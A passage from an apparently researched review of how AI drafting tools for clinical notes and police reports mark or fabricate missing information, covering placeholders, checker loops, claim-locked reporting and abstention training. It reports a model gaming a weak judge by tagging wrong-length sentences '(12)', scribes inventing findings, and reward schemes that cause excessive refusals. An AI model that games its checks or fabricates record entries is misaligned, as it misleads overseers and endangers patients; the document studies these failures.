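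Fuller input takes time to write, though. *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (2025) describes clinicians who used a model to turn rough notes into SOAP notes. Many doubted it could handle their usual scribbles, so they wrote much more detailed input, and the extra writing often cancelled out the time the model saved.

Developers can also tell the model how to mark a gap. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues at Optum, a US health company, gave two models the same prompt for writing notes from 250 synthetic consultations. The prompt prohibited invented details and told the models to write "Not documented" if the transcript did not give the patient's main complaint.

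GPT-4.1 also used the phrase under other headings, such as allergies and vital signs, and averaged 3.44 such markers per note. The other model, a small version of Google's Gemma that the researchers had trained on 9,250 sample notes, used none. In all 250 cases, it also used the abbreviated section headings from its training notes instead of those in the prompt. Training apparently outweighed the instructions, as expected from the imitation argument. But the prompt also included an instruction to omit absent data from the Objective section, which partly explains the small model's lack of markers.

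A general instruction to be faithful may have little effect. In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) had models summarise clinical trials with and without one. Human reviewers found that 14 of 117 summaries written without the instruction (12.0%) reversed the direction of the result, compared with 10 of 112 written with it (8.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. This is only indirect evidence about gaps, because reversing a result is an error about information the model had. Usman's more specific instruction reduced fabrication in prose, but mostly failed when the form had required fields.

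#### Placeholders in police reports

Draft One inserts a bracketed placeholder where the audio lacks information that a report would normally contain. A one-page sample draft about a traffic stop has seven, including "[INSERT method of speed determination]". An officer who tries to submit a report that still contains a placeholder gets an error message. This makes the gap harder to overlook than a phrase like "not documented", which can stay in the finished text unnoticed.

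But the officer does not have to supply the information. According to Police Magazine, Axon says officers can fill in a placeholder or remove it, and EFF, a US digital-rights group, points out that they can delete one quickly. Deleting it leaves the gap unmarked, so a prosecutor would not know that the draft had contained a placeholder for how the officer measured the speed.

A placeholder can also encourage a person to make something up. One in the sample is for the officer's observation of the condition of the driving licence, which implies that the officer examined it. An officer who writes the report hours later might fill it in with a plausible detail.

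Police agencies can require officers to change a minimum share of the words in a draft, ranging from 10% to 40%. Deleting a placeholder does not count towards the minimum, but replacing it with new text does. This gives officers a reason to fill gaps, although they can also reach the minimum by moving words around.

Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* had 24 outside experts rate 59 reports that officers wrote alone and 59 that they wrote with Draft One. The experts did not know which were which. The Draft One reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97 out of 5) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same for completeness (3.83 against 3.73).

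Axon attributes part of this result to its efforts to prevent speculation, but none of the ratings measured whether the statements were true. The completeness scale deducted points for missing details, so, like the rubrics described earlier, it could favour a guess. No published trial appears to compare fabrication with and without placeholders. Researchers could run the same recordings through both versions and count invented details in the drafts and in the reports officers submit.

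### Checking the draft against the transcript

Fatehi and colleagues' main experiment tested whether checking and rewriting could make the small model's notes acceptable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed four checks on each draft:

- It extracted the claims in each section and tested them against the transcript.
- It listed the clinical facts in the transcript and looked for them in the note.
- It checked whether the sections were consistent and contained the right kind of information.
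- It classified each unsupported claim by type and severity.

If a note failed, the model that had written it received the feedback and tried again. The software then replaced only the sections with problems. If $n_k[s]$ is section $s$ after round $k$, $r[s]$ the rewritten section and $T$ the set of sections that received feedback, the next version is

$$n_{k+1}[s] = \begin{cases} r[s] & \text{if } s \in T \text{ and } r[s] \text{ is not empty} \\ n_k[s] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

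A correction to the Plan therefore can't introduce an error into the examination findings. The researchers added this rule because the small model sometimes damaged one section when asked to fix another, even when told to leave the good sections alone.

The table shows results for different limits on the number of rounds, where one round means a single draft without rewriting. "Critical" claims are the unsupported claims that the judging model rated most serious.

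| Maximum rounds | Small model: notes accepted | Small model: critical claims | GPT-4.1: notes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8% | 26 | 74.8% |
| 3 | 75.2% | 13 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 6 | not tested |

A note with any critical claim could not pass, so the remaining six critical claims were all in rejected notes. With a limit of three rounds, the researchers sent the small model's 62 rejected notes to GPT-4.1. The combined system produced an acceptable note for 249 of the 250 consultations.

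The fall from 26 to 6 is encouraging, but the same judge gave the feedback and counted the errors, so the small model may partly have learned what that judge would accept. No clinician checked the notes, and the consultations were synthetic.

Checking made up 91% of the cost when GPT-4.1 wrote every note and 99% when the small model wrote first. Starting with the small model cost more overall, at about 20 cents per note compared with 12, because it needed more rounds.

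#### Unsupported entries that can still pass

Fatehi and colleagues' prompt also bans standard phrases from the Plan, such as "follow-up in N weeks" or a statement that the patient received education, unless the consultation covered them. If the checker finds an unsupported item in the Plan, the model must delete it rather than reword it to sound more plausible. This rule is sensible because Fox and colleagues found invented advice in scribes' notes.

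The checker does not fully enforce the ban. Its instructions for the Plan exempt general phrases such as "educate the patient" as unverifiable. One accepted GPT-4.1 note states that the patient received education about the procedure, which may be true but falls under this exemption.

A larger loophole in the acceptance rule is that unsupported claims that "may reflect clinical reality" do not count against the note's accuracy. The judge could classify "lungs clear" in a note of a telephone call as an invented finding, which counts, or as a reasonable but unstated assumption, which doesn't. A note could contain several such assumptions and still pass if the judge rated none of them critical.

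The checker also accepts every "Not documented" without comparing it with the transcript. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note says "Allergies: Not documented", the accuracy check would approve the entry. The completeness check might catch the error, but allergies are not one of its six categories, and a note can miss up to 10% of the listed facts and still pass. The study therefore does not report how often GPT-4.1 marks information as missing when it is in the transcript.

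Fatehi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's higher completeness score (98.5%, against 95.2% for the small model) came partly from marking absent information. But their formula counts how many facts from the transcript appear in the note, and a marker for something the transcript lacks cannot add to that count. The judge may have scored notes higher when they looked thorough, but the study did not test this.

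### Why checkers overlook omissions

A false "not documented" omits something the transcript contained, and model judges have trouble finding omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one fact. In 293 pairs, one note omitted a fact from the transcript, and in 202 pairs, one note added or altered a fact.

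Across eight designs, judges rated the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when it had been omitted. A judge that scored at random would do so about half the time.

In practice, a judge sees one note and has no correct version to compare it with. Two designs that gave a yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness flagged 40–42% of the notes that had an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt improvement did not produce a usable detector.

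Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A system that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete ones. A single prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Fatehi and colleagues' completeness check is similar, so it probably works better than asking an open question about what is missing, but it may still overlook many omissions.

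Fox and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fact that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. They cite an earlier experiment, AbsenceBench, in which models found deletions much more easily when researchers put a placeholder where the text had been. This is an argument for flagging gaps, because a marker such as "Allergies: not documented" gives a checker a statement to test. But the checker has to treat the marker as a claim, and Fatehi and colleagues' checker does not.

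The same weakness could affect audits that rely on model reviewers. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in Fox and colleagues' audit of three scribes, but 54–86% in other published audits. Fox and colleagues' reviewers may have missed some omissions, although different counting rules could also explain the lower share.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

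Ordinary software can make some checks more reliable. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports that fixed checks found all 27 defects planted in medical manuscripts, while a model given a single prompt found 11. Fixed checks work best for errors that a programmer can specify in advance. A program could confirm that every required heading has text or an approved marker under it, but not whether anyone had listened to the patient's lungs.

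### Letting software insert the facts

Another option is to copy facts directly from the record instead of having the model write them. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes software for hospitals in Taiwan. The model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers told it not to introduce new values, and nurses had to confirm every note. The developers considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so the software now displays the vital signs directly from the record.

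Fan and colleagues extend this idea to statistical reports in a method they call claim-locked reporting:

1. Software turns the results of an analysis into a list of claims. Each claim includes its source, numbers, direction and how strongly the report may state it.
2. Other software checks the claims for known risks and can weaken or remove them.
3. A fixed program writes the numbers and tables.
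4. The model writes only short passages that connect them.

In one brain-scan study, 10,041 connections appeared to differ between people with and without obesity. Once the analysis accounted for body mass index, only eight did. An ordinary model could report only the first figure. The claim-locked system stores both figures as one claim and requires cautious wording.

The table compares it with other methods that received the same results. "Same numbers" measures how closely the figures in the brain-scan reports matched when the researchers repeated the process. "Reversed results" is the share of clinical-trial summaries that got the direction wrong, among those that gave a clear direction.

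| Method | Same numbers | Reversed results |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes freely | 32.3% | 12.0% |
| Model writes with a faithfulness instruction | 26.0% | 8.9% |
| Model writes, then checks and revises | 15.2% | 10.1% |
| Model chooses values for a template | 61.1% | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked | 98.5% | 0.0% |

The researchers also reviewed the numbers in the trial summaries that had no match in the evidence. They found no harmful fabrications in the claim-locked summaries, compared with rates of about 2.5% for the template and 5.9% for free writing. Claim-locked reports on the brain scans took a median of 77 seconds, compared with 112 for free writing.

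The system reversed no results largely because the software copies a direction it already has. This shows that the copying is reliable, but not that the system interprets evidence better. The connecting passages could still add unsupported content. Human reviewers of excerpts from the brain-scan reports counted an average of 0.53 unsupported statements in the claim-locked excerpts and 1.65 in the freely written ones.

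Claim-locked reporting prevents fabrication better than it flags gaps. The software creates a claim only if it has evidence for every required part, so a missing result does not appear in the report. To mark the gap, a developer would have to add a rule that prints "no result available".

The method also needs structured data. A hospital has such data for a temperature from a connected thermometer, but not for an examination that the doctor described in conversation. A model would first have to extract those findings, and any error it made would become a locked claim.

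### Training models to abstain

Training can make models less likely to abstain. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on competition maths problems, rewarding each correct answer. They then gave the models problems with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. In every prompt they invited the models to reply "I don't know", but the trained models almost never did.

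The researchers repeated the training with 10% of the problems made unanswerable. A model earned one point for a correct answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a problem has probability $u$ of being unanswerable, and the model would solve it with probability $p$ if it were answerable. Answering earns $(1-u)p$ on average and declining earns $u$, so declining pays when

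$$u > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

If every training problem has an answer, the chance $u$ that a problem is unanswerable is 0, and a model never gains by declining. Once some problems have no answer, it helps the model to look for signs that information is missing. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem that has an answer should decline if $u$ exceeds one third.

| Model | Declined unanswerable maths problems: ordinary → mixed training | Correct on school maths: ordinary → mixed training |
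|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% |

This is stronger evidence for the scoring argument than Kalai and colleagues' theory alone, because the two versions of each model differed only in a tenth of their training problems. The remedy worked for three of the four models. Accuracy losses were larger on a set of 40 competition problems, at 3 to 10 percentage points. In a sample the researchers checked, about 13% of the altered problems were not valid unanswerable problems, so the training may sometimes have rewarded a model for declining a problem it could solve.

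After the mixed training, Qwen2.5-7B also declined 94% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 1%, although the training covered only maths. The researchers had no matching set of answerable factual questions, so they could not tell whether the model had learned to recognise unanswerable questions or had become more likely to decline any factual question.

#### Rewards that depend on confidence

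According to *KARL* (2026), earlier rewards for abstention reduced hallucination but made models decline to answer too often and lowered their accuracy. Newer methods try to balance hallucination against excessive abstention. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) estimates the probability $p$ that a model will answer a question correctly and sets a basic reward of $1-p$ for declining, so answering has the higher expected reward when $p$ is above one half. The method also lowers the reward for declining if the model has been declining too often and raises it if too rarely.

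*TIAR* (2026) describes another method, in which the user chooses a risk level $t$ between 0 and 1 and the model scores $2t - 1$ for declining to answer. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores $-1$, declining has the higher expected score when $p$, the probability of answering correctly, is below $t$. A user could choose a high $t$ for a prescription and a low one for a quiz.

These rewards suit hard questions better than gaps in documents, because a sufficiently confident model would still write "lungs clear" when nobody had listened to the patient's chest. For documents, the reward has to depend on whether the input supports the entry.

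*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to this. A judging model finds the first sentence of the reasoning that identifies missing information, and the reward encourages the model being trained to stop there. This addresses a failure seen in DeepSeek-R1, which often expressed doubt early in its reasoning but answered anyway.

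#### Confessions

OpenAI has tried training models to report their own failures after answering. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second output in which the model lists what a good answer required, whether its answer met each requirement and what it was unsure about. Training rewards this "confession" only for honesty. The model keeps the reward for its original answer even if it admits to cheating, so it has less reason to hide it.

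One argument for training models to confess is that an honest admission is easier to write and to check than a convincing lie. In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and a weak model judged the results. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, so the judge detected failures less reliably. The accuracy of the model's confessions still rose to nearly 100%, although the same weak judge assessed them.

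In other tests, training helped mainly by making the model more likely to admit when it had failed a requirement. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the untrained model rarely made false admissions.

A scribe trained this way might write "lungs clear" in the note and then confess that the transcript contained no examination. The doctor would benefit only if the software displayed the confession or used it to correct the note. Confessions were also less reliable when the model was confused, so a model that treated its own "lungs clear" as evidence, as in the self-delusion described earlier, might not confess that the examination was missing. Barak and colleagues did not report a test on professional documents.

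### The cost of too many markers

Markers can make a document harder to use. At GPT-4.1's average of 3.44 markers per note, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would read about 69 markers a day. Many would concern details that don't matter for the visit, such as the family history of a patient with a sore throat. A template could limit markers to information that might affect the patient's care, such as drug allergies before a prescription.

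Markers for missing information also cause problems for software. A database that expects a number for blood pressure may reject "not documented", so it needs an accepted value for missing data. Draft One deliberately blocks unfinished reports, which works because an officer is there to complete them. An unattended overnight process that did the same might stop.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, added text to 300 hospital records and had models summarise them. Adding AI-written summaries made the new summaries slightly worse, but adding the same amount of standard template text had little effect. Short, uniform markers for missing information may therefore do little harm when a model later reads the record, although the researchers did not test such markers.

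Cautious wording is a poor substitute for a marker such as "cause not discussed", because a phrase like "possible heart failure" gives the next reader something to investigate. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues added a diagnosis that was absent from the record and worded it as a possibility. The main model repeated 24.6% of these diagnoses when they were related to the patient's main illness and 16.1% when they were not. It nearly always kept the cautious wording, but a clinician who reviewed a small sample thought that most of the repeated diagnoses that were truly unsupported could lead to unnecessary tests or changes in care.

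### Whether reviewers catch invented entries

Every remedy leaves some errors for people to find. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a review of official guidance on AI scribes, found that the main safeguard is for clinicians to check the output. It warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, makes this safeguard unstable.

The best available measurement of how often doctors catch errors in AI drafts comes from a study by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. If doctors caught a third of the invented entries in clinical notes, a scribe that invented 30 entries would still leave 20 in patients' records. The rate for notes could be higher or lower, because a doctor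 who has just seen the patient knows more than someone reviewing a message.

In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff surveyed reported hallucinations in the scribe's output, including allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed. A fifth of those who reported hallucinations said they were frequent. These figures cover only the errors that staff noticed, so they don't show how often the scribe made them.

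Draft One has an optional test of whether officers read their drafts. The software inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. An officer who only skimmed the draft could spot these sentences and still miss an invented speed limit. A better test would insert plausible errors, and the software would remove any the officer missed before the report left the system.

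It may be hard to learn from past reports how officers handle placeholders. When they use Draft One with another company's record system, the working draft exists only in a browser tab and disappears when they close the tab. Axon logs who generated a draft, but EFF argues that neither police chiefs nor independent researchers can meaningfully audit how officers use the tool.

None of these studies tested whether markers help reviewers find other errors. Markers might make doctors read more carefully, or lead them to assume that the software has already checked every unmarked passage. Researchers could plant the same invented findings in two sets of drafts, add markers for real gaps to one set, and count how many invented findings doctors caught in each. Repeating the trial with more markers per note would show how many it takes before doctors begin to skip them.
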